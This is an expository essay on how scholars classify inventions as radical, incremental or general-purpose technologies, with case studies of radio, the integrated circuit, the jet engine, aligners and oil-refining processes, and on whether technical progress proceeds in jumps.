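# Fundamental and incremental innovation: how historians and economists classify radio, the integrated circuit, the jet engine and other inventions

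## What is being classified, and why it matters

Historians of technology and economists classify inventions in two main ways. The older way is by how far an invention departs from earlier practice. An incremental innovation improves an existing product or process but keeps its basic design and principle. A radical innovation breaks with existing practice, although scholars disagree about what has to change. This approach grew out of the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who put innovation at the centre of his account of capitalism in the first half of the twentieth century. The newer way dates from the early 1990s, when economists began to single out a few general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving, and which make invention more worthwhile in the industries that use them. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples.

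### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Researchers distinguish between "invention" and "innovation", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. An invention is a new way of doing something, an innovation is its first practical or commercial use, and diffusion is its later adoption by people and firms.

The zip fastener went through invention, innovation and diffusion. The invention was the "clasp-locker", which Whitcomb Judson, a Chicago inventor, patented in August 1893 to replace the long laces on boots. It worked but often jammed, and the public largely ignored it at the Chicago World's Fair that year, according to Lemelson-MIT's short biography *Whitcomb Judson*. Judson's company had middling success selling it, according to Hagley, a museum and library in Delaware, and those first sales were the innovation. In 1913 Gideon Sundback, an engineer at the company, made the fastener sleeker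 and more reliable. The US Army put it on clothing and gear during the First World War, manufacturers were using it in all kinds of clothes and shoes by the late 1920s, and the fashion trade accepted it in the mid-1930s. This diffusion ended some forty years after the patent.

Even an object as simple as the zip is hard to date. Before Judson, Elias Howe, better known for the sewing machine, designed a forerunner that resembled an elaborate drawstring, but he never seriously tried to sell it. Judson's version used hooks and eyes, whereas the fastener on modern trousers is recognisably Sundback's. Someone who dates the zip to 1893 will call Sundback's work an incremental improvement, but someone who dates it to 1913 may well call it the invention itself.

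Gaps of several decades between invention and innovation are common. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, attributes this partly to the different requirements of the two tasks. People can invent almost anywhere, including at a university, but bringing a product to market usually takes a firm with production skills, knowledge of its customers, a distribution system and money. Sometimes other necessary technology is also missing. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had quite advanced ideas for a flying machine, but he lacked suitable materials and, above all, an engine. His ideas could not be put into practice until others had invented the internal combustion engine for other purposes.

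The product also keeps changing after its launch. The first versions of nearly all important innovations, from the steam engine to the aeroplane, were crude and unreliable. Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, in a 1986 paper that Fagerberg quotes, called it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date, because later improvements may matter far more economically than the original. This makes inventions hard to classify, because people usually apply the label "radical" to the first version even though the economic effects that make the invention worth discussing come from the improved ones.

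Diffusion tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off, so a graph of users against time looks like a stretched letter S. Electric motors supplied about 4 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898 and levelled off at around 90 percent about four decades later. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall 2004) describes two mechanisms that can each produce this curve. In the first, buyers differ in how much they stand to gain, with most of them near the average. As the price falls, the few who gain most buy first, then the large middle group, then the few who gain least. In the second, buyers may be much alike but learn about the product from neighbours who already have it, so adoption speeds up as the number of owners grows and slows when few people are left to hear about it.

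The speed of adoption varies widely between products. The washing machine took more than forty years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters. Radio entered American homes at about the same time, in the early 1920s, and spread much faster. Hall suggests that hand-operated washing machines were a fairly good substitute for automatic ones, whereas nothing else did the job of a radio. Rosenberg observed that an old technology often improves under pressure from the new one, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. Because both technologies are changing, the size of the break between them depends on when they are compared.

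### Technology as knowledge

The word "technology" can mean a machine, the activity of applying knowledge, or the knowledge itself. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar use it to mean the knowledge. Their 2005 book defines technology as "the set of ideas specifying all activities that create economic value", and their later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, keeps that definition. Bronze, as a technology, is the knowledge of how to make and use bronze, and a bronze axe is an artefact that embodies that knowledge. In their account, a worker's skill, the arrangement of machines on a factory floor, or a legal form such as the limited company can also embody technological knowledge. The definition excludes pure science and general principles such as mechanical advantage, but it includes knowing how to build a lever that exploits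 that principle.

What is being classified matters when historians try to date a technology's arrival. Some accounts of electrification emphasize the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that inventors had been developing dynamos for decades and that it was the steam turbine that made commercial electric power possible. Bekar and colleagues answer that no single artefact was critical. The dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and the transmission line all contributed to one growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, and the turbine was a separate technology that complemented it.

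This answer settles the dispute about the dynamo, but a body of knowledge has no obvious boundary. If "electricity" covers a century of separate inventions, its importance is beyond dispute, but under a narrower definition the same history becomes a series of useful, fairly modest devices. Many disagreements about whether something is radical or general-purpose are about where to draw this boundary.

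### Productivity and patents as evidence

Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so economists look for its traces, mostly in productivity statistics and in patents.

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Statisticians calculate it by subtracting the growth rates of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of total costs, from the growth rate of output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent, for a weighted total of 1.7 percent. The remainder, after rounding, is 0.8 percent.

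Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, warns against the common reading of that remainder as the rate of technical progress. The remainder also contains measurement errors, omitted inputs and changes in how firms organise work, which is why the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. It can also leave out some technical progress. Statisticians generally count the labour and equipment used in research among the inputs, so the progress that this spending buys does not show up as output gained without extra inputs. A single figure for the whole economy also does not show which invention produced it.

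Patents are closer to the individual invention. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from a defined area of technology, and it cites earlier patents that the invention builds on or is connected to. *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2016) distinguishes backward citations, which a patent makes to earlier patents, from forward citations, which it receives from later ones. Researchers have taken a small number of backward citations as a hint of novelty, and numerous or technically varied forward citations as a hint of influence.

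Patent citations are only hints, because the inventor, the patent attorney and the examiner all add to the list, each for different reasons. Patent offices also sort inventions by technical function, without regard to markets. The economist Jacob Schmookler found a manure spreader and a toothpaste tube in the same subclass, which covered dispensing semi-solid materials. This sorting helps researchers who want to map technology without relying on sales figures, but inventions that are close together on such a map may serve unrelated markets.

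### Why anyone classifies inventions

Much of economists' motive for classifying inventions came from dissatisfaction with their own growth models. In the usual model, output is a function of capital and labour, multiplied by a number, *A*, that represents the state of technology. When *A* rises, the economy produces more from the same inputs, but the model does not explain why *A* rises. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, the paper that brought general-purpose technologies into growth theory, complained that economists had known for over thirty years that technical change was the main force behind growth, yet still could not distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". Historians had long made such distinctions, chiefly about steam, electricity and semiconductors, but in a form that economists could not use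 in their models.

Their example of what a single number leaves out is the electric motor. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through belts and shafts, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the floor in the order of the work. Part of the gain came from cheaper energy, and the rest came from redesigning factories. The motor made the redesign worthwhile, but factory owners had to work out how to do it themselves.

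This link between a technology and its users matters for research policy. A chip maker that improves its chips makes its customers' research more valuable, but collects only some of that value in the price. A customer that finds a new use for chips enlarges the market and so encourages better chips, which benefit all the other customers without their paying for the discovery. Each side bases its investment on its own return. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late". This is an argument for public support, or at least for closer coordination between makers and users. The argument is stronger for some technologies than for others, and a government that mistakes an ordinary product for a general-purpose technology will pay for benefits to other industries that never arrive.

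Classification also affects forecasts, because it determines which past cases a new technology is compared with. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) concludes from past cases that new applications can take a long time to spread. This is a reason for patience with a new technology that has not yet raised growth, but only if it is a general-purpose technology. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, studied five earlier general-purpose technologies for clues to the effects of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The method is sensible if 5G belongs in the same class. If it is mainly a faster version of the fourth generation, earlier upgrades of mobile networks would be better comparisons and would probably suggest a smaller effect.

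### Three inventions that are hard to place

Radio carries signals as electromagnetic waves, without a wire. The chronology in Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* (1949) runs from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments in 1887, through a message that Guglielmo Marconi received over two miles in 1896, to regular broadcasting in 1920.

An integrated circuit combines transistors and other electronic components on a single semiconductor chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958.

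A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes an aircraft forward by expelling the hot gas backward. The first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939.

Histories of technology present radio, the integrated circuit and the jet engine as landmarks, but scholars classify them in different ways. In the case of radio, Levinthal (1998), a study of wireless communication from Hertz to the mobile telephone, argues that the critical events were moves of existing technology into new uses, where it then developed differently, rather than transformations of the technology itself. Langlois (2019), in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, treats radio as a system assembled from many parts and calls one of those parts, the vacuum tube, "arguably" a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues treat radios as some of the many devices that electricity powers.

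The integrated circuit has a stronger claim to wide use, but scholars disagree about whether to classify it separately or as part of a broader technology. Langlois lists the vacuum tube, the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor as four related technologies that arguably qualify as general-purpose. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat semiconductor technology as a whole as the general-purpose technology of their era, with the integrated circuit as its central case. Bekar and colleagues give that status to the electronic computer and place chips in the cluster of technologies that supports it.

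The jet engine was a radical change in engineering because it replaced the piston engine and propeller with a different way of producing thrust. Yet the National Science Board's examples of general-purpose technologies leave it out, while including the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering. Bekar and colleagues count the aeroplane as a general-purpose technology, but only under the wider of their two definitions, which accepts a technology with a single use if most of the economy relies on it. This does not settle whether the jet engine should count too.

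Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: how far an invention broke with earlier practice, and how widely it came to be used. Some scholars do so openly, and regard general-purpose technologies as the extreme cases of radical innovation. But evidence about one question does not settle the other. The felt-tipped pen, Field's example, is used in every trade but was only a small improvement on existing pens, though Bekar and colleagues would keep it off their list of general-purpose technologies because it has close substitutes. The jet engine was a large break, but its main use is still propelling aircraft, although its close relatives also drive ships and electricity generators.

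## Four meanings of radical and incremental

Writers on innovation have judged whether an invention is radical by the new knowledge it requires, the improvement in performance, the effect on existing skills, or the reach of its economic effects. They often disagree about an invention only because they use different criteria. The jet engine required engineers to master a new way of producing thrust and gave airlines a much faster aeroplane. Much of what the makers of piston engines knew lost its value, but firms outside aviation mostly carried on as before.

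### A break in knowledge

In the best-known illustration, Schumpeter wrote that you can add as many mail coaches as you please and you will never get a railway. A coaching company could improve its service with better horses, better springs and more frequent runs, but no series of such improvements would produce a locomotive. Schumpeter used the example to distinguish economic development from mere growth, which can proceed by small steps. Development, in his sense, takes the economy to a position that it cannot reach by small steps from the old one.

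The railway did not descend from the mail coach, but it had ancestors in mining. Mines had run wagons on rails for centuries, and steam engines had pumped water out of mines for some ninety years before the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in 1804. The example therefore shows a break between one way of carrying passengers and the next, but the technology behind the railway developed more gradually. Schumpeter's category could also include changes other than new technology, such as opening a new market or reorganising an industry.

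The economic historian Joel Mokyr classified inventions by how new the idea was. In his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*, he defined a macroinvention as a radical new idea, without clear precedent, that emerges more or less from nothing. Microinventions are small steps that improve and adapt techniques already in use, for example by saving fuel or making a machine last longer. Mokyr thought microinventions were far more numerous and accounted for most productivity gains. But he also thought they run into diminishing returns, so progress would slow without a new macroinvention to improve.

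Mokyr defines a macroinvention by its idea alone, so it need not matter much to the economy. The hot-air balloon of 1783, for example, had almost no precedent but carried little freight in the years that followed. The definition's weak point is the phrase "without clear precedent", because historians who believe all invention is gradual can usually find a precedent if they look hard enough.

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi classified innovations as radical if they start a new technological paradigm and incremental if they make progress within an existing one. He borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions and used it to mean a pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems with chosen scientific principles and materials. He called the ordinary progress that engineers make within a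 paradigm a technological trajectory. Under this criterion, a radical innovation can still draw on earlier ideas.

Dosi argued that technical and economic circumstances interact to select a paradigm, which then narrows what engineers look for. For decades, designers of vacuum tubes made them smaller, sturdier and less power-hungry. The transistor, which controls current inside a solid, lay outside that line of work, and once it existed engineers began a different series of improvements. Dosi was arguing against two simpler explanations of technical change. On the "demand-pull" view, inventions appear because buyers want them, which Dosi thought reduced invention to choosing among existing options. On the "technology-push" view, science drives technology forward regardless of economic conditions.

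By this criterion, an invention can be radical even if it applies established science. The transistor is an example, since physicists had worked out much of the quantum theory of solids by the 1930s. The criterion does not specify how broad a paradigm is, however. The integrated circuit counts as progress along a trajectory if the paradigm is semiconductors, but as a new start if the paradigm is separate components wired together.

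### A leap in performance

Some scholars define radical innovation by how much faster or cheaper a product becomes, since customers notice this and seldom care which scientific principle the product uses. In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (1986), the management scholars Tushman and Anderson called an advance a technological discontinuity if it is so large that the older technology cannot compete, however much its makers enlarge it, redesign it or make it more efficient. This definition covers both products and ways of making them, and Rothaermel and Hill later adopted it in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005).

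Tushman and Anderson studied the airline, cement and minicomputer industries. In each they tracked the best performance available, such as the seat-miles a year that the most capable airliner could fly, and looked for jumps. Airliner performance jumped with the DC-3 in the 1930s, the first jets at the end of the 1950s and wide-body jets about ten years later. One jump in cement came with Thomas Edison's long kiln, essentially a bigger version of kilns already in use. The DC-3 mostly combined features that other aeroplanes already had. Both count as discontinuities in performance, but neither looks much like a new paradigm in Dosi's sense.

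Other writers set numerical thresholds. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, report a 1998 definition by Rice and colleagues, in which a discontinuous innovation has the potential to improve performance five to ten times and to cut costs by 30 to 50 percent. One of the examples was a General Motors hybrid vehicle. Hybrid cars do not go five times as far on a litre of fuel as ordinary ones, so this example relies heavily on potential rather than achieved improvement.

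A fixed threshold at least makes it possible to classify an innovation early. Tushman and Anderson's definition compares the new technology with every improvement that might still be made to the older one, and nobody can be sure how far the older one can improve until its makers have tried. Both definitions require choosing what to measure, and a new product is often better in one respect and worse in another. Park and Magee doubt that anyone has reliably shown such leaps in performance. In their reading of the performance records, technologies improve exponentially over the long run, and in a fast-moving field a few missing data points can make steady improvement look like a jump.

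### Skills destroyed and skills enhanced

Tushman and Anderson's more influential idea was to sort discontinuities by their effect on an industry's existing firms. A competence-destroying discontinuity requires new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product. A competence-enhancing one builds on existing know-how, so skills learned with the old technology remain useful.

Tushman and Anderson expected many new firms to enter and established firms to leave after a competence-destroying change. After a competence-enhancing change, they expected few firms to enter and more to leave, because the established leaders would strengthen their position. Their data supported the basic hypotheses, but the test was uneven because the airline industry had no competence-destroying change.

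The airlines in the study could still use their skills after the jet arrived, because they flew aircraft and did not build them. A jet still needed routes, crews, maintenance and passengers, and airlines knew about all of these. A manufacturer of piston engines was in a much worse position. When the criterion is skill, whether an invention is radical depends on whose skills are considered, so the same machine can be radical for its makers and incremental for its buyers.

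In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found even this too coarse, because one innovation can make part of a firm's knowledge useless and leave the rest as valuable as ever. They distinguished component knowledge from architectural knowledge. The first covers the individual parts of a product and the basic concept behind each, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan. The second covers how the parts fit and work together.

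Henderson and Clark illustrate four types of innovation with a firm that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation, because the concepts and the arrangement of the parts stay the same. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation, because it introduces compressors, refrigerants and new relations among the parts. A small portable fan is an architectural innovation. It still has a blade, a motor and a control, but the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, so designers must work out again how the size of one affects the other. Modular innovation is the opposite case, in which a new concept replaces one component but the arrangement stays the same, as when a digital dialling device replaced an analogue one in telephones. Henderson and Clark present all these distinctions as matters of degree.

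Architectural innovation is dangerous to established firms because their knowledge of how components fit together has become habit. Industries tend to settle on a dominant design, a set of basic choices that engineers stop revisiting. After carmakers settled on the petrol engine, for example, they did not reconsider steam for each new model. From then on, firms study the components intensively and seldom rethink how they fit together. At a fan maker, the motor and blade groups meet every week because motors and blades affect each other, and each group learns what it can safely ignore about the other's work. Everyone can see that a radical innovation makes these habits out of date, but the parts in an architectural innovation all look familiar, so the two groups may go on discussing the wrong things.

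Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print the pattern of an integrated circuit. In a two-year study, they interviewed more than a hundred people and collected data on the costs and sales of every development project from 1962 to 1986. The basic concepts of printing with light stayed the same, although the finest printable detail shrank from fifteen or twenty microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to less than half a micron in some models. Yet four times a new arrangement of the parts brought a new market leader. Canon took 67 percent of sales of "proximity" aligners, then Perkin-Elmer took 78 percent of scanners, GCA 55 percent of the first generation of "steppers", and Nikon 70 percent of the second.

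In nearly every case, the former leaders invested heavily in the new machines. Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, was the first to sell an aligner with a proximity mode. In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer, which can cause damage, so proximity mode keeps the mask a small distance away. Kasper treated this as a routine extension and slightly modified the mechanism that its older machines used to separate mask and wafer between exposures. That mechanism had never needed to be very accurate. Now it had to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer during exposure, and whether it could do so depended on all the parts around it.

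Customers complained, and Kasper blamed their errors in processing wafers, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released its own proximity aligner, with a redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and called it a copy. Kasper's sales fell steadily until it left the industry in 1981. GCA's staff later called Nikon's stepper a copy too.

This is good evidence that a modest-looking innovation can bring down a market leader, but it does not show how often that happens. Henderson and Clark picked the industry partly because it offered several examples. They also acknowledge that Kasper had other troubles, including rapid changes of top management and difficulty running a high-volume factory.

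One of Henderson and Clark's shorter examples is the portable transistor radio. In the mid-1950s engineers at RCA, a leading American radio company, built a prototype, but the company saw little point in a product that seemed inferior. Sony used small transistor radios to enter the American market, for years with technology licensed from RCA, and RCA had great difficulty catching up. Henderson and Clark call this innovation architectural because RCA was already accomplished in transistors, radio circuits, speakers and tuners. The label fits only if the starting point is RCA's laboratory rather than the ordinary radio set. A transistor amplifies a signal by a different principle from a vacuum tube, so Sony's radio had a new concept in a central component compared with the radios already in people's homes. By Henderson and Clark's own scheme, that moves it towards the modular or the radical.

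Aircraft makers understood that they would have to learn about jet engines, but they did not foresee how differently the new engine would interact with the rest of the aeroplane. Henderson and Clark count this failure among the reasons for Boeing's rise to leadership. Although the jet engine was a radical innovation, some of the harm to established aircraft makers came from an architectural change that they had not noticed.

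Rothaermel and Hill argue that whether a firm is ruined when its technical skills become obsolete depends on what else it needs to sell the new product. Electronic calculators made the engineering skills of mechanical-calculator firms obsolete. The new machines also needed no servicing and sold through ordinary office suppliers, so the old firms' service and sales networks lost their value too. Biotechnology also displaced laboratory skills, but the established drug companies had specialised assets that let them form alliances with the newcomers. Rothaermel and Hill followed four industries over 26 years and found broad support for this pattern. After a competence-destroying change, established firms as a group did worse where newcomers could buy everything else they needed on the open market, and better where newcomers needed specialised assets.

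### Economic reach

The economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez, in a 1988 essay, looked beyond the firm and the industry and arranged innovations in four levels.

- Incremental innovations go on more or less continuously in every industry. Many come from engineers and users in the course of their work, without any research programme.
- Radical innovations are discontinuous events, usually the result of deliberate research. Nylon could not have come from improving rayon plants, nor nuclear power from improving coal-fired power stations. Even so, a single radical innovation tends to have a fairly local effect on the economy.
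- Changes of technology system affect several industries and combine radical and incremental innovations with new forms of organisation. An example is the cluster of synthetic materials, petrochemicals and moulding machinery that grew up between the 1920s and the 1950s.
- Changes of techno-economic paradigm affect nearly the whole economy, including how managers run firms. Each depends on a key input, such as cheap oil or the microchip, that is rapidly falling in price, seems almost unlimited in supply and has uses in a great many products.

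Freeman and Perez's "paradigm" is much broader than Dosi's, which applies to a single field of engineering. Bekar and colleagues describe Freeman and Perez's version as a constellation of key technologies and their supporting structure, and treat it as a forerunner of the concept of a general-purpose technology.

The four levels combine two measures. The first is the kind of knowledge involved, which separates nylon from a better rayon plant and follows Schumpeter's argument about coaches and railways. The second is how much of the economy changes, which separates nylon from the microchip. An invention that is technically modest but alters a dozen industries therefore has no obvious place among the levels. Freeman and Perez can answer that wide effects come from clusters of innovations and rarely from a single one. That is probably right, but it means that economic reach does not describe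 individual inventions.

Defining radical innovation by its effects also makes those effects harder to study. If an innovation counts as radical only when it transforms the economy, then radical innovations transform the economy by definition. *How Innovative Are Innovations?*, a study of how surveys measure innovation, argues for recording an innovation's novelty separately from its impact. Researchers can then ask what kinds of spending produce novel products and whether novel products have larger effects.

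### Novelty, uniqueness and later influence

In *When is an invention really radical?*, Dahlin and Behrens (2005) tried to combine novelty and influence without confusing them. They define a successful radical invention as one that is novel (unlike earlier inventions), unique (unlike other inventions of its own time) and influential on later technology. An analyst can check novelty and uniqueness before a product goes on sale, and so list potentially radical inventions, but can judge their influence only later.

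They tried this on 581 tennis racket patents granted between 1971 and 2001, judging how similar two patents were by comparing the earlier patents each cited. Six patents met all the conditions. Industry experts regard two of them, the oversized racket and the wide-body racket, as radical inventions. The other four may be false positives or real novelties that the trade has forgotten.

The mechanical procedure found the two rackets that experts would have named, which is encouraging. The rackets also show that "radical" is a relative term. An oversized racket is still a frame with strings across it, and nobody would class it with the transistor. Dahlin and Behrens measured radicalness within one field, where a large change to a racket can stand out as clearly as a large change to a computer does among computers.

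Uniqueness is the most doubtful condition, because important inventions often have more than one inventor. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines independently in the 1930s. Taken literally, the condition would count this against the jet engine, although having two inventors does not make it less of a break with the propeller.

### Could it have come from earlier knowledge?

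The strictest criterion concerns the origin of an idea. In an online discussion of how to recognise a fundamental breakthrough, one participant proposed that nobody could have developed it from earlier knowledge, and that it must also form the basis of further developments. The participant argued that the laser fails this test because it developed directly from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. That theory was the most recent fundamental breakthrough the participant could think of.

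Another participant replied that quantum electrodynamics had antecedents as well. Physicists built it on Maxwell's wave theory of light and on studies of the photoelectric effect and radiation from hot bodies. The jump to the theory may have been longer than the jump from the theory to the laser, but that is a difference of degree, and anyone who draws the line between them needs to justify it. Also, if only a handful of ideas in history qualify, there are too few to tell whether such breakthroughs are becoming more or less common.

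The history of the laser suggests a further objection. A laser works by stimulated emission, in which light passing an energised atom causes it to give off more light of the same kind. Einstein described this process in 1917, ten years before Paul Dirac's first paper on quantum electrodynamics, so the essential principle was even older than the criterion's defender supposed. Yet Theodore Maiman did not build the first working laser until 1960. Physicists first had to find ways to keep enough atoms energised and to send the light back and forth between mirrors.

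The classification depends on what "could be developed from earlier knowledge" means. If it means that known laws of physics allow the device, the criterion mostly measures how advanced science was at the time. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 would be more fundamental than the laser because thermodynamics did not yet exist, but the same engine would not count as fundamental if it had first been built two centuries later. If it means that a competent engineer could have developed the device by routine work, the laser has a good claim to be fundamental. But patent examiners apply much the same test when they ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, and a very large number of inventions pass it every year.

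The forum participants also tried a criterion based on capability, under which a fundamental breakthrough lets people do something that no amount of money could buy before. Splitting the atom qualifies, because until then physicists could only wait for natural radioactive decay, whose rate they could not change. This criterion is easier to apply, but it excludes many inventions that most people would want to count as fundamental. It excludes the electric bulb because oil lamps already gave light, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane because people had already flown in balloons.

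The limited evidence available counts against requiring a radical idea to have no precursors. Park and Magee note that most theories of innovation treat the recombination of existing knowledge as the main source of new technology, and unfamiliar combinations as the most likely to produce something radical. *The technological origins of radical inventions* (2010) examined 157 patents selected from more than 300,000 and found that the radical ones drew more on existing knowledge than the others, and from a wider range of fields. The study identified radical inventions by their influence on later patents, so it does not rule out a few unprecedented ideas that led nowhere. But if the most influential inventions draw the most on earlier work, a definition that excludes inventions with precursors will leave out many of the cases that people most want to explain.

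### One invention, several verdicts

The meanings sometimes agree. Park and Magee cite the blue light-emitting diode as an invention that is very important under every theory of innovation. The three products below are harder to classify because each is radical in at least one respect and incremental in another.

| | Knowledge | Performance | Existing skills | Economic reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
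| Jet airliner | Radical: a new way of producing thrust | Radical: a jump in Tushman and Anderson's airline record | Radical for makers of piston engines, incremental for airlines | Limited: mainly air transport |
| Sony's transistor radio | Incremental for RCA, which already had the technology; more radical beside a vacuum-tube set | Mixed: portable, but apparently inferior at first | Architectural: RCA knew the parts but fell behind | Limited: one consumer product |
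| Proximity aligner | Incremental: the same optical principles | Mixed: less damage to masks and wafers, but coarser detail | Architectural: Kasper's experience misled it | Limited: one kind of factory equipment |

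## Whether technical progress makes jumps

Some historians and economists think that all technical progress is gradual, so the line between radical and incremental inventions is arbitrary. They argue that every invention has antecedents and combines existing parts, and that most of the benefit comes from later improvements rather than the first version. If they are right, Mokyr's macroinventions and Dosi's new paradigms look like breaks only because people leave out the steps before and after them.

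Both premises are largely true, but progress can still jump. Researchers have found some jumps in performance records, though an invention's fame is often a poor guide to whether it produced one.

### Every invention has antecedents

In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan traced ships from the floating log to the vessels of his own time. He found a long accumulation of small changes and no moment when anybody invented the ship. Abbott Payson Usher, a Harvard economic historian who wrote *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929), took a middle position, that individual acts of insight matter but a major invention needs many of them, usually from different people.

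Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* uses examples including the waterwheel, the printing press, the steam engine and the transistor. An online review, *books* (2012), lists four parts of Basalla's theory: artefacts are very diverse, new ones are small variations on old ones, people introduce novelties for many reasons (including play), and the less useful variants die out. The steam engine is a good example of this continuity. Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines for half a century when James Watt, whom popular accounts credit with the steam engine, began improving them.

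The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the premise its most general form in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), which argues that technologies are combinations of earlier technologies and go on to become components of later ones. The jet engine, one of the book's main examples, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and engineers had built versions of all three before. Arthur still considers a technology radically new if it achieves its purpose by a different principle from the one people used before, and the jet engine meets that test. The premise therefore counts against macroinventions in the strict sense, which have no clear precedent, but it is compatible with new paradigms.

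Gradual improvement can cause a jump in performance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Until the end of the First World War the fastest way across was by ship, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, some four times as fast as the fastest liner. The Atlantic record therefore reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed all at once.

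### Most of the gain comes later

The best evidence for the importance of later improvements comes from oil refining. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, which splits heavy molecules from crude oil into lighter ones for petrol. William Burton's process of 1913 heated oil under pressure in batches. The Tube and Tank process of 1922 was one of several that ran continuously. Eugene Houdry's process, in commercial use from 1936, added a catalyst, and the fluid process of 1942 used a powdered catalyst that flowed like a liquid.

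Enos divided the history of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. In the beta phase, refiners build larger plants, adopt advances from other industries and become more skilled. The table shows how much labour and raw material each process needed to make enough petrol for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

| Process and period of improvement | Labour at the start (hours) | Labour at the end (hours) | Raw material at the start (thousand gallons) | Raw material at the end (thousand gallons) |
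|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, 1913–22 | 56.0 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Houdry, 1938–42 | 4.7 | no figure | 6.5 | no figure |
| Fluid, 1942–55 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

Labour per unit of transport fell by a factor of 140 between 1913 and 1955. Improvements to processes already in use account for a factor of about 34, and changes from one process to the next for a factor of about four. Two of the new processes at first needed more labour than the ones they replaced. Almost all of the saving in raw material also came during the periods of improvement. If anything, this calculation overstates the contribution of the new processes, because Enos had no figures for Houdry's process after its improvement, and the fall from 4.7 hours to 0.8 therefore includes any savings from that improvement. Enos concluded that the improvements were as significant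 as the innovations themselves by almost any measure except originality.

For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Hollander had similar access to a single company, Du Pont, which opened thirty years of detailed cost records from several of its rayon plants. He found that technical change explained a very high proportion of the gains in productivity. Later writers usually cite the study for another finding, that minor technical changes together cut costs by more than major ones did. This supports the gradualists, but the study covers only plants that already made rayon, so it leaves out the invention of rayon.

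That omission matters because how far a process can be improved depends on the process itself. Refiners had to shut down Burton's apparatus every day or so to clean it, and more skill would not have made a batch process continuous. In 1922 the Tube and Tank process needed a third more labour than the improved Burton process, but by 1938 it needed less than half as much. Nobody can say how far refiners would have improved Burton's process if they had kept working on it, but much of the later gain probably depended on switching to a process that was no better at first.

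The fluid process shows the same dependence. It saved labour from the start, but by Enos's figures it also burned more than twice as much fuel as Houdry's. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the process was no more profitable than its rivals in 1942, and its potential emerged over the next fifty years through a stream of improvements, none as brilliant as the original concept. Most of the gain came later, but its timing does not establish its cause. If the first version earned nothing extra by itself and the improvements were impossible without it, there is no sensible way to divide the gain between them.

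The gradualists have a better case about individual inventors. Four people or teams had similar ideas for continuous cracking between 1909 and 1915. When Houdry's process proved useful, a group of oil companies set out to get around its patents and had the fluid process working within about six years. Later improvements depended on somebody taking the step, but probably not on any particular person.

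### Converting a jump into years

Grace's Atlantic example comes from a project by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted historical evidence on whether progress in artificial intelligence might be abrupt. The project examined 37 performance trends, or 38 by its final count. For each trend, the researchers collected successive records and extrapolated the past rate of progress. When a record exceeded the extrapolation, they converted the excess into years of progress at the past rate.

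If a record has been rising by a steady amount each year, the researchers can divide the new gain by that amount and subtract the years since the last record. If it has been growing by a steady percentage, they calculate how many years of growth at that rate would produce the ratio of the new record to the old one. At 11 percent a year, for instance, a doubling represents between six and seven years of growth.

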